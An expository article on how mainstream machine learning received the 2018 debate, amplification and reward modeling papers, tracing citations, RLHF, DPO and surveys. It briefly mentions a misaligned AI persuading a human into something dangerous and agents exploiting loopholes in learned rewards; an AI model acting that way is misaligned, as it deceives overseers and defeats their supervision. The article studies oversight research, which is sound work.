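# How academic machine learning received the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and reward modeling

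## The three 2018 papers and the audience they addressed

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to evaluate unaided. Much of its vocabulary dates to three papers that researchers posted online in 2018. A team at OpenAI in San Francisco proposed debate in May and iterated amplification in October, and a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, set out reward modeling in November.

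The authors belonged to the safety community, made up of researchers, funders and forum writers whose main concern is risk from advanced AI. But they wrote in the form and vocabulary of mainstream machine learning, the much larger group of researchers who publish at the field's main conferences and mostly work on other things. Whether and how those researchers took notice is a separate question from whether the proposals were good.

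### When nobody can grade the work

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of its performance that the training procedure can increase. Labels on photographs and scores in video games can both provide one. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the October paper, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei remarked that the field usually takes the signal for granted and studies how to learn from it. Most real work has no formula for calculating the signal, so a person has to supply it by doing the task or judging the result.

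Agents can learn a good deal from human judgments of their behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such judgments to train simulated robots and Atari players. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices by giving every moment of a clip a numerical reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, then trained the agent on the predicted rewards. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, which anyone can recognise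 but nobody could have steered the robot through by hand.

All three 2018 papers start from the problem that the method fails once people can no longer recognise success. Christiano and Amodei gave the examples of designing a transit system and managing every detail of a large network's security. A plan for either might contain a flaw that no reviewer would spot, and a system trained on the reviewer's approval would learn to produce plans that look right.

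### Three ways to stretch human judgment

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks one winner, so the agents are in direct competition. In their example, the agents debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument on which the agents still disagree, rather than survey every destination. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which they treated as an open empirical question. They gave three reasons for optimism and ten reasons to worry, including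 that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

"AI safety via debate" reported one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier as the judge. Two programs that could see the whole digit took turns revealing single pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After six pixels, the judge chose the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. This result is little evidence of how well people would weigh arguments, and the paper acknowledged that it had a "proposal only" for debate in natural language.

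Iterated amplification relies on a different assumption, that a person who cannot do a large task can still identify its parts. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person splits this task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and keeps splitting until a piece is as small as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Training starts with the smallest tasks, which the model learns from human demonstrations. The person then takes a slightly larger task, gives its pieces to the model and combines the answers, and the model learns to produce the combined answer without the person's help. The improved model then helps the person with the next larger tasks.

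"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" proposed amplification as a training method and tested it on five algorithmic problems, including finding the shortest path between two points in a graph. In these tests, a program that knew how to split each problem took the human's place. The model did about as well as one trained directly on the correct answers, though it never saw those answers.

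The November paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), came from DeepMind. It built on the 2017 method, now under the name reward modeling, which learns a reward function from a user's feedback and then trains an agent to maximise it. For tasks the user cannot evaluate, the paper added a recursive version, in which agents already trained this way help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. If the new agent writes research papers, for example, helper agents check whether the experiments were sound, the result is new and the prose is clear, and the user judges the paper using their reports. Leike (2019) presented the same example on slides as a reviewer's checklist.

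Leike and colleagues wrote a research agenda that listed five challenges, such as agents that find loopholes in the learned reward, and matched them with ten approaches. They ran no new experiments, and the plots of Atari results come from an earlier paper. They warned readers not to treat the agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

The three proposals are closely related. Irving and colleagues reported that they came upon debate while trying to understand amplification, although the debate paper appeared first. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses a different training method. When Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind paper to forum readers in *New safety research agenda*, a commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda. A later researcher who cites all three papers together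 may therefore be treating them as one idea, and nothing in the papers rules out that reading.

### Written for machine learning readers

Each paper ties its proposal to something a machine learning researcher of 2018 already respected. For amplification this was Expert Iteration, the method behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. In Expert Iteration, a search procedure uses the current network's suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, the network learns to imitate the search, and the cycle repeats. Amplification uses the same loop but replaces the search with a person who consults copies of the model. OpenAI explained that Expert Iteration strengthens an existing signal (who won the game), while amplification has to build one from scratch.

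Irving and colleagues also used Go as an example. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but the novice can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end. In this sense, they saw AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, as already a debate system, with the rules of Go as the judge.

"AI safety via debate" made the comparison exact using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The paper replaced the human judge with an arbitrary algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

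- If H answers alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. Irving and colleagues matched this with supervised learning.
- If a model supplies a candidate solution x and H only checks it, the question becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?" These problems form the class NP, which they matched with reinforcement learning.
- If an opponent may reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" Each further turn adds another alternation. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

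Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such hard questions. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge does only some addition and one primality check, even though the range is far too long for anyone to go through. "AI Safety via Debate" calls all this an analogy, and the label is needed because the theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power.

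Leike and colleagues borrowed the same analogy, with credit, but mainly addressed reinforcement learning researchers. They defined alignment as a sequential decision problem, using a partially observable Markov decision process, the textbook model of an agent acting on incomplete information, without the reward function that textbooks assume is provided. They also argued that researchers already used misaligned objectives in their daily work, a point that readers with no interest in superintelligence could accept. Researchers scored translation systems by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and image generators by the Inception score, and both measures give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

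Other passages are aimed at the AI safety community. The debate paper discusses whether a misaligned AI could talk a human into something dangerous, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two writers central to that community. It also thanks the participants of an AI strategy retreat run by the Future of Humanity Institute. News of the proposals reached both audiences as well. Six days after OpenAI's post, Beth Barnes gave a seminar on debate at Cambridge University's engineering department (Barnes 2018, *AI Safety via Debate*). The setting was academic, though Barnes later wrote a progress report on debate with Christiano for the AI Alignment Forum. Forum readers heard about the DeepMind agenda one day after it went online.

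The laboratories presented the work modestly. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* described its experiments as "quite preliminary". In an October post, OpenAI wrote that amplification was "in its very early stages" and that it had completed experiments only in "simple toy algorithmic domains". It published anyway because it thought the idea could become a scalable approach to safety, and it ended the post by inviting interested readers to consider joining the company.

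### Preprints and proceedings

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Machine learning researchers usually post preprints on arXiv, a free server whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research but do not referee it. Peer review happens mostly at conferences, which count for more in this field than journals. Authors submit a full paper, several other researchers read and score it, and the organisers accept a minority of submissions for the published proceedings. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Acceptance counts towards jobs and degrees, and lets authors present their work to people who were not looking for the topic.

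The DeepMind agenda appears to have stayed a preprint. The arXiv record for Leike and colleagues shows a single version, dated 19 November 2018 and filed under machine learning, with no journal reference. Leike's own publication list names a conference for the 2017 preferences paper but gives only a year for the agenda. The debate paper seems to have stayed a preprint too. Irving and two co-authors cited it as an arXiv preprint in their slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a follow-up they presented at ICML in 2024. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theory paper on the proposal, also cites it as an arXiv preprint. Irving and colleagues cited the amplification paper as a preprint as well.

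The 2017 paper passed peer review and appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings. It shares Christiano and Amodei with the two OpenAI papers, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg with the agenda. *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, which NeurIPS published in 2018, is an even closer comparison, and the agenda reprints two of its figures. In that paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on a mix of demonstrations and preferences and beat an imitation baseline in seven games.

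So neither the names nor the subject kept this work out of the main conferences. The kind of document probably mattered more, since reviewers look for new results and an agenda has none. But we can't tell from a missing venue whether a paper was rejected or never submitted, and Leike argued in favour of writing conference papers. Researchers can also cite preprints. Irving and colleagues cited AlphaZero, one of the most celebrated results of the period, from a preprint.

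### Grades of reception

Researchers can respond to a paper in ways that a reference list does not tell apart, and five grades are useful here.

A *passing citation* lists a paper as background or motivation without using its method or results. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They cited all three 2018 papers together as examples of theoretical frameworks and toy problems, then ran an experiment of their own design. Leike, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote one of the three, so researchers can cite even their own work in passing.

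*Substantive use* means testing, extending or implementing a proposal, or arguing with it. *Criticism* is substantive use that disputes a proposal or one of its assumptions, and it often accompanies other kinds of substantive use. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) objected that the 2018 debate scheme requires the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and works only if that system is deterministic. They then designed protocols that need only a polynomial number of steps. This is about as deep as engagement gets, but it came from Google DeepMind, and Irving was also first author on the 2018 paper. The depth of a response therefore has to be judged separately from its distance from the original authors.

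*Parallel work* uses a similar method without visible reliance on the 2018 papers. It is easy to mistake for evidence of their influence, because the ideas are older than the papers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014, so a later paper on learning from preferences may draw on that earlier research and not on the safety teams' work.

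*Silence* means that a work doesn't mention any of the papers, even though at least one would have been relevant. It is the hardest grade to interpret, because a researcher who doesn't mention the debate paper may never have come across it, or may have read it and thought it useless. Citation totals combine the first three grades and leave out parallel work and silence.

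## What citation counts and publication studies show

None of the three 2018 papers has an agreed citation total. For the debate paper, one website that collects citation data lists 163 citations and another lists 219, about a third more. Any claim about the papers' uptake based on such totals would be guesswork.

### Why the totals differ

A citation index matches entries in papers' reference lists to the works they name. Totals vary partly because each index covers a different set of citing papers. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) compared three indexes before measuring the field's growth. Google Scholar had the most material, including preprints, but its quality was very uneven. Web of Science had few papers on so new a subject. They tuned their searches on Scopus, as a compromise between quantity and quality, then ran them on all three. An index that leaves out preprints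 will undercount citations to a paper like the debate proposal, because many of the works that cite it are preprints too.

Indexes also have difficulty matching references to papers. Most journal and conference publishers register a permanent identifier, called a DOI, with an agency named Crossref, and many indexes use Crossref's records. The debate paper by Irving and colleagues has a DOI that arXiv issued through a different agency, DataCite, so an index that relies on Crossref may fail to connect some references to the paper. This probably accounts for part of the disagreement, though nobody can tell how much from the totals alone.

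Citation totals can vary widely depending on the rule for counting. The citation-ranking website Rankless has a profile of Jan Leike, lead author on the reward modeling agenda. Its headline lists 70 papers and about 7,200 citations, but just below, it lists 12 papers and 35 citations. The smaller citation count uses data from OpenAlex, an open index, and includes only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited. The two citation counts differ by a factor of about 200.

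*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scored 94 influential alignment papers by hand for their philosophical positions. It started from four "seed papers", chosen by expert judgment and because each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Two of the four are related to the 2018 papers: the 2017 preferences paper and the 2022 InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a large language model. None of the 2018 papers is among the four, but the list was meant to have only a handful of starting points, so a paper could have more than 1,000 citations and still be left off.

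### Dates, employers and averages

Total citation counts don't show whether interest in the three 2018 papers grew before or after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and there are no reliable year-by-year counts. Growth before that date would suggest that researchers took up the proposals on their merits, while later growth might only reflect the rush into language models.

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel published *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, mainly to help donors compare organisations. They collected Google Scholar citation counts for nearly every item that could have one, but their software retrieved only totals, without the dates of the citations. They also warned that citations at best measure how much discussion a paper attracts, which they considered a poor guide to its importance.

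Their catalogue does show roughly how small the surrounding literature was. For 2019 it lists 92 technical safety papers in traditional academic formats, 73 of them from organisations with an explicit focus on safety. That share is probably too high, since Riedel and Deibel searched those organisations most thoroughly. They also excluded any paper that would probably have been written even without concerns about transformative AI. A robotics paper that used reward modeling to train a better gripper would not qualify, however much it owed to Leike and colleagues. The catalogue therefore leaves out much of the mainstream response to the 2018 papers.

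Even good yearly citation counts would need correcting, because reward modeling papers heavily favour recent work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) analysed the references of more than 50,000 papers. In reward modeling papers, 62.2% of citations went to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics, an older subject. Reward modeling papers from 2025 cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, about half the age of a 2018 paper at the time.

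Growth of the field can inflate citation counts. If the yearly number of papers on reward modeling rises tenfold while the share citing the 2018 agenda falls by half, the agenda's yearly citations still rise fivefold. A rise in citations after 2022 would therefore be compatible with fading interest.

Citation counts also vary with authors' employers. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) compared AI papers by author affiliation. Papers written jointly by universities and companies averaged over 50% more citations than company papers and three times as many as university papers. Company papers therefore averaged up to twice as many citations as university papers. The cause could be quality, computing resources, publicity or the laboratory's fame. Whatever the cause, the fair comparison for the debate paper is with other OpenAI papers from 2018, not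 the average machine learning paper.

Averages are also misleading because most papers in every group in the same study had fewer than ten citations, and a few very famous papers pull the mean far above the typical count. The same caution applies to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which reported an average of 33 citations for a safety article and 16 for an AI article of any kind. The comparison suggests that safety research as a whole was read, but it doesn't show who read it or whether a few papers received most of the attention.

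### A hundred citing papers

Suppose an index without these defects gave two papers, A and B, 100 citations each. Someone then reads every citing paper and sorts it by who wrote it and how it uses the cited work. The numbers are invented.

| Citing papers | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passing citation, safety community | 55 | 20 |
| Passing citation, mainstream machine learning | 37 | 50 |
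| Substantive use, safety community | 7 | 10 |
| Substantive use, mainstream machine learning | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Papers A and B have the same citation count in the index, but mainstream researchers tested, extended or disputed the proposal in B twenty times and the one in A only once. Looking up the citing researchers' affiliations is less helpful than it might seem, because 37 of A's 38 citations from mainstream researchers only mention it. Someone has to read the sentences in which the citations occur to tell mentions from engagement with the proposal.

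Citation counts are a crude measure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites the debate paper only in passing, but it adds one to that paper's total, as does the paper Brown-Cohen and colleagues devoted entirely to repairing the debate scheme. A paper arguing that debate cannot work would also add one. A hundred pieces of parallel work with methods like those in A would not change the table.

### Growth of the field before and after 2018

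Publication studies measure a whole literature rather than the reception of individual papers. Juric and colleagues searched for eleven topics, from adversarial robustness to AI policy, in work from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, and retrieved the data in January 2020.

They found that research had increased markedly since 2015, three years before the debate paper. Most of the growth was in interpretability, the study of how to explain what a model is doing. Longer-term topics attracted less attention, including reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. Much of the literature they captured also had little to do with scalable oversight. The journals with the most technical articles were *Expert Systems with Applications* and *IEEE Access*, and the keyword "fuzzy systems" appeared 929 times.

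The 2018 papers cannot explain the rise, which began earlier and happened mostly elsewhere. The study also could not have detected much of a response to them. Its data stop little more than a year after the DeepMind agenda appeared. Its search terms include "AI safety" but nothing specific to debate, amplification or reward modeling, and its query for value alignment returned only papers that also contained the word "ethics". Juric and colleagues acknowledged that their queries might over- or underestimate the volume of research, and that they had not read every paper they counted.

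They wrote that a considerable amount of interesting safety research never reached peer-reviewed outlets and appeared only as preprints, blog posts or even comments on blog posts. They thought this made ideas harder to share and reinvention more likely. If they were right, some later work that resembles the 2018 proposals was developed independently, and might have cited the 2018 papers if those had been better published.

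### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers can measure contact between research communities by co-authorship instead of citations. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

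Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. They counted 2,874 pure safety papers, with a score of 1, 2,959 pure ethics papers, with a score of 0, and 609 mixed papers. They scored authors the same way, excluded anyone with only one paper, and drew a network linking coauthors.

In that network, 83.1% of the links stayed within one camp. The network was significantly more divided than random versions made by shuffling the camp labels among authors, or by rewiring the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

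This is good evidence of a division between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. But the reception of the 2018 papers concerns a different boundary, between the safety community and mainstream machine learning. Roytburg and Miller described safety research as including robustness and distributional shift, in which a system is given data unlike its training data. Many people work on these topics without particular concern about advanced AI, and the keyword method can count them as safety researchers. The filter also removed about 94% of the original papers, and most mainstream machine learning would be among them.

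Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because they regarded citations as noisy and as "imperfect signals of intellectual reception", which is a fair description of the problem in the table above. But a researcher can build on the debate paper without writing a paper with Irving, and a co-authorship network does not record that influence. Roytburg and Miller also excluded arXiv preprints, partly because preprints skip peer review and partly because many later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice. The 2018 papers are therefore outside the data both because of their date and because they are preprints.

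If contact between safety researchers and the mainstream is as concentrated as contact between safety and ethics, a few people who work in both areas could account for most of the substantive use of the 2018 papers. This is a hypothesis, and a citation total would not show such concentration either.

### Whether outsiders check alignment results

Navaie (2026) argued in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment needs stricter standards of evidence than ordinary machine learning, and planned a survey of at least 30 alignment papers to compare current practice with those standards. Navaie registered the protocol in advance and has reported a pilot with ten papers. Four of them concern RLHF, three red-teaming and safety evaluation, two interpretability and one robustness.

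None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations in some detail.

Zero out of ten is compatible with a fairly wide range of true rates. Navaie used the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a small sample. When a sample of n papers has no positive cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). For ten papers this is 27.8%, which supports Navaie's conclusion that independent verification is not common in alignment research. For the four RLHF papers alone it is 49%, which is too high to support much. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of papers, not for errors of judgment by the one person who classified them all.

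The measure also counts an independent check of a paper's main claim only if the paper cites it, so someone must have carried out the check before the paper appeared, which is rare in any field. The coding would miss later replications, which would be in other people's papers. The sample also had no category for debate or amplification. The pilot gives a reason to expect few independent tests of the 2018 proposals, but finding out whether any exist would require a search for them.

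### A place in academic surveys

Survey articles provide a different sort of evidence, because their writers choose which works a newcomer should know. For this purpose, the Zagreb study's discussion is more useful than its counts. In their recommendations for future research, Juric and colleagues singled out all three 2018 papers as the most interesting current work on value alignment. They classed amplification and reward modeling as cooperative approaches and debate as adversarial. They also listed open questions about feasibility, including whether errors stay within bounds as the process repeats and whether a machine could learn to split up the tasks by itself.

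By early 2020, three academics at a university faculty of electrical engineering and computing in Zagreb had read the 2018 papers closely enough to see what the proposals had in common and where they might fail. They had no evident tie to OpenAI or DeepMind. They clearly took the work seriously, but they didn't test any of it, and three people are a small sample of the field.

The proposals later became standard material in surveys. *AI Alignment*, a peer-reviewed survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, explains amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate as approaches to scalable oversight. Their inclusion suggests that they had become an accepted part of the literature, since reviewers and readers expect a survey to cover the recognised options. It is weaker evidence that researchers used them, because survey authors aim for complete coverage and will include a proposal that few people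 have tried, especially when a subject has few proposals to choose from.

Surveys can lower the citation counts of the papers they cover. A researcher who needs one reference for scalable oversight can cite a survey or *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda from which Roytburg and Miller took the term. Neither citation adds to the count of a 2018 paper, even if the researcher learned about debate from that paper.

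## How research on learning from human feedback used the reward modeling paper

The DeepMind agenda proposed both ordinary reward modeling and recursive reward modeling, in which trained agents help a person judge the next agent. Ordinary reward modeling, under the name RLHF, became a standard way to train language models, but the recursive version did not.

RLHF's success is weaker evidence than it may seem that mainstream machine learning took up the 2018 reward modeling paper. Most of the method predates that paper, and the papers that made RLHF standard cite the 2018 paper mainly for things other than the method.

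### The training loop

The 2017 preferences paper already used the whole loop, in which people compare clips, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the three steps at the same time, so that new comparisons could correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changed.

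Their formula for predicting choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In the form now usual for language models, x is a prompt, y₁ is the response the person preferred, y₂ is the response they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability, and training minimises the average of

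loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

If the model scores the preferred response two points above the other, it gives the person's actual choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points below, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. Only differences between scores matter, as with Elo ratings in chess, a comparison that Christiano and colleagues made.

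Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the loop from simulated robots and Atari games to text. They started from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four continuations. A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what people have judged, so a language model that drifts far from its starting point can earn high scores with nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on a reduced reward,

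R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, ρ is the probability under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced strings of repeated words. Ziegler and colleagues took this idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and co-authors, so it didn't come from the agenda either.

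Two more OpenAI papers brought the method close to its present form. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it on the much wider range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking supplied up to 36 comparisons. The contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

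The 2018 agenda added very little beyond a name to the loop of learning a reward model from human feedback and training a policy on it. Leike and colleagues treated comparisons as one form of feedback among several. They also argued for keeping the reward model separate from the policy, because someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is trying to achieve. The rest of the agenda was a research programme for finding a method that would keep working for superhuman agents and be cheap enough that nobody gained by skipping it, with a list of the obstacles to building one.

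The recursive version was the agenda's other large addition. It depends heavily on the assumption that, for many tasks people care about, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Each helper agent's task also has to be simpler than the task of the agent it helps to judge, or the hierarchy never reaches a level where a person can give feedback unaided. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow as they passed up the hierarchy.

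### What the OpenAI papers cited

The three OpenAI papers and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) cover the period when learning from human feedback went from experiment to product. Their reference lists show what each used from the 2018 papers.

| Citing paper | Reward modeling agenda | Debate paper | Amplification paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Introduction and conclusion, as a reason to learn rewards for language | Same passages, same purpose | Same passages, same purpose |
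| Stiennon and colleagues | Introduction, as the reference for "reward learning" | No citation | Future directions, as a way to help people evaluate outputs |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Introduction, evaluation and discussion, for the goal of following users' intentions; discussion, as a proposal that builds on RLHF | Discussion, as a proposal that builds on RLHF | Discussion, as a proposal that builds on RLHF and as an example of work on small synthetic problems |
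| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Introduction, as theory or toy problems; related work, for splitting up problems | Introduction, as theory or toy problems; related work, for models that criticise other models | Introduction, as theory or toy problems; related work, for splitting up problems |

Most of these are passing citations. Ziegler and colleagues based their training method on the 2017 paper, Stiennon and colleagues based theirs on the work of Ziegler's team, and Ouyang and colleagues based theirs on both language papers. Stiennon and colleagues also traced their reward model to "learning to rank", research that includes work on ordering search results by what people click.

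The agenda mainly influenced how Ouyang and colleagues stated their goal. They took from it the aim of training models to act in accordance with the user's intentions, and many people have since read about alignment in those terms. They turned to a different paper for criteria that their contractors could apply: models should be helpful, honest and harmless.

Ouyang and colleagues also repeated, without citing it, the agenda's argument that developers might not adopt an alignment method that made models worse or much more expensive. They showed that theirs needed little extra computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. The resemblance to the agenda isn't surprising, since Leike was by then one of the two leaders of the OpenAI team.

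Every paper in the table shares at least one author with a 2018 paper. Christiano co-wrote the first three and Leike the last two, so the table shows a small group developing its own ideas. Citations don't show all of these connections. Stiennon and colleagues did not cite the debate paper, but they thanked Irving, its first author, for guidance on earlier versions of the project.

In the introduction to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues grouped all three 2018 papers with two other works as "primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". They contrasted these with studies of people supervising current models, such as the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, which didn't address what would change if the models were superhuman.

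This is a fair description of the 2018 papers, which reported only small experiments or none. A team including Leike still wrote this five years later, which suggests that recursive reward modeling hadn't progressed far beyond the proposal.

Burns and colleagues worked on the agenda's central problem but tried another solution. They used a weak language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on its labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the stronger model achieved:

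performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the stronger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 models supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised that share to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the strong model was trained as a reward model for ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

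That supports the agenda's reason for proposing recursion. But the recursive scheme is meant to improve the supervisor's judgment, while Burns and colleagues hoped the student would generalise beyond a poor supervisor. So a paper can work on the problem the agenda posed and cite the agenda in passing.

### How university researchers used the method

Academics were already working on learning from preferences before ChatGPT appeared. Two 2021 papers from the University of California, Berkeley, dealt with the kind of reinforcement learning described in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. One of them, *B-Pref*, presents a benchmark for such methods, credits Christiano and colleagues with the framework, and restates their formula. It also warns that the reward model may infer people's preferences wrongly if it does not account for the particular ways their judgments are biased or irrational.

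*PEBBLE* (2021) reduces the amount of human feedback needed to train an agent. The agent first explores without feedback, so that people have more varied behaviour to compare. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for the agent's stored experience. In a test that used 1,400 queries to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

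The amount of feedback needed is the first obstacle on the agenda's list, but limiting the time people spend giving feedback was already a main aim of the 2017 paper. *PEBBLE* is therefore good evidence that academics had taken up reward modeling, but weak evidence that they did so because of the agenda.

The largest academic change to the method came from Stanford. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It starts from a known solution. For a given reward r and penalty β, the best possible policy is

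π*(y|x) = (1 / Z(x)) ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

where ρ is again the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same solution in 2019 to check how close their training came to the optimum. DPO's contribution was to turn it round and express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it adds up over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

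loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x) ) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the reference point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) presents its removal of the separate reward model as a simplification. The method keeps the mathematics of preference learning but loses one of the agenda's main safety arguments for it. Leike and colleagues had hoped that people could inspect the reward model to check what an agent was aiming for, independently of how well it achieved it. In DPO the reward model is implicit in the language model, which the paper's subtitle calls "secretly a reward model", and this makes it much harder to examine.

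By 2025, this material was in textbooks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) teaches RLHF, then introduces DPO as a response to the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still gives the reward model's loss as background, citing Bradley and Terry for the model and the Stanford team for DPO.

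These explanations credit a statistics paper from 1952 or work from 2023, and omit the safety teams in between. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. The term fits the 2017 paper better than the 2018 agenda, since the 2017 paper already contained the loop. If such works cite the agenda elsewhere, it is most likely for the goal of alignment, as it was at OpenAI.

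### Criticism and the difficulties already on the list

The reward modeling paper listed five obstacles: the amount of feedback, its coverage of situations the agent has not yet encountered, loopholes in the reward model, outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and agents that behave badly despite a correct reward. Later critics of RLHF raised many of the same problems, with far more evidence.

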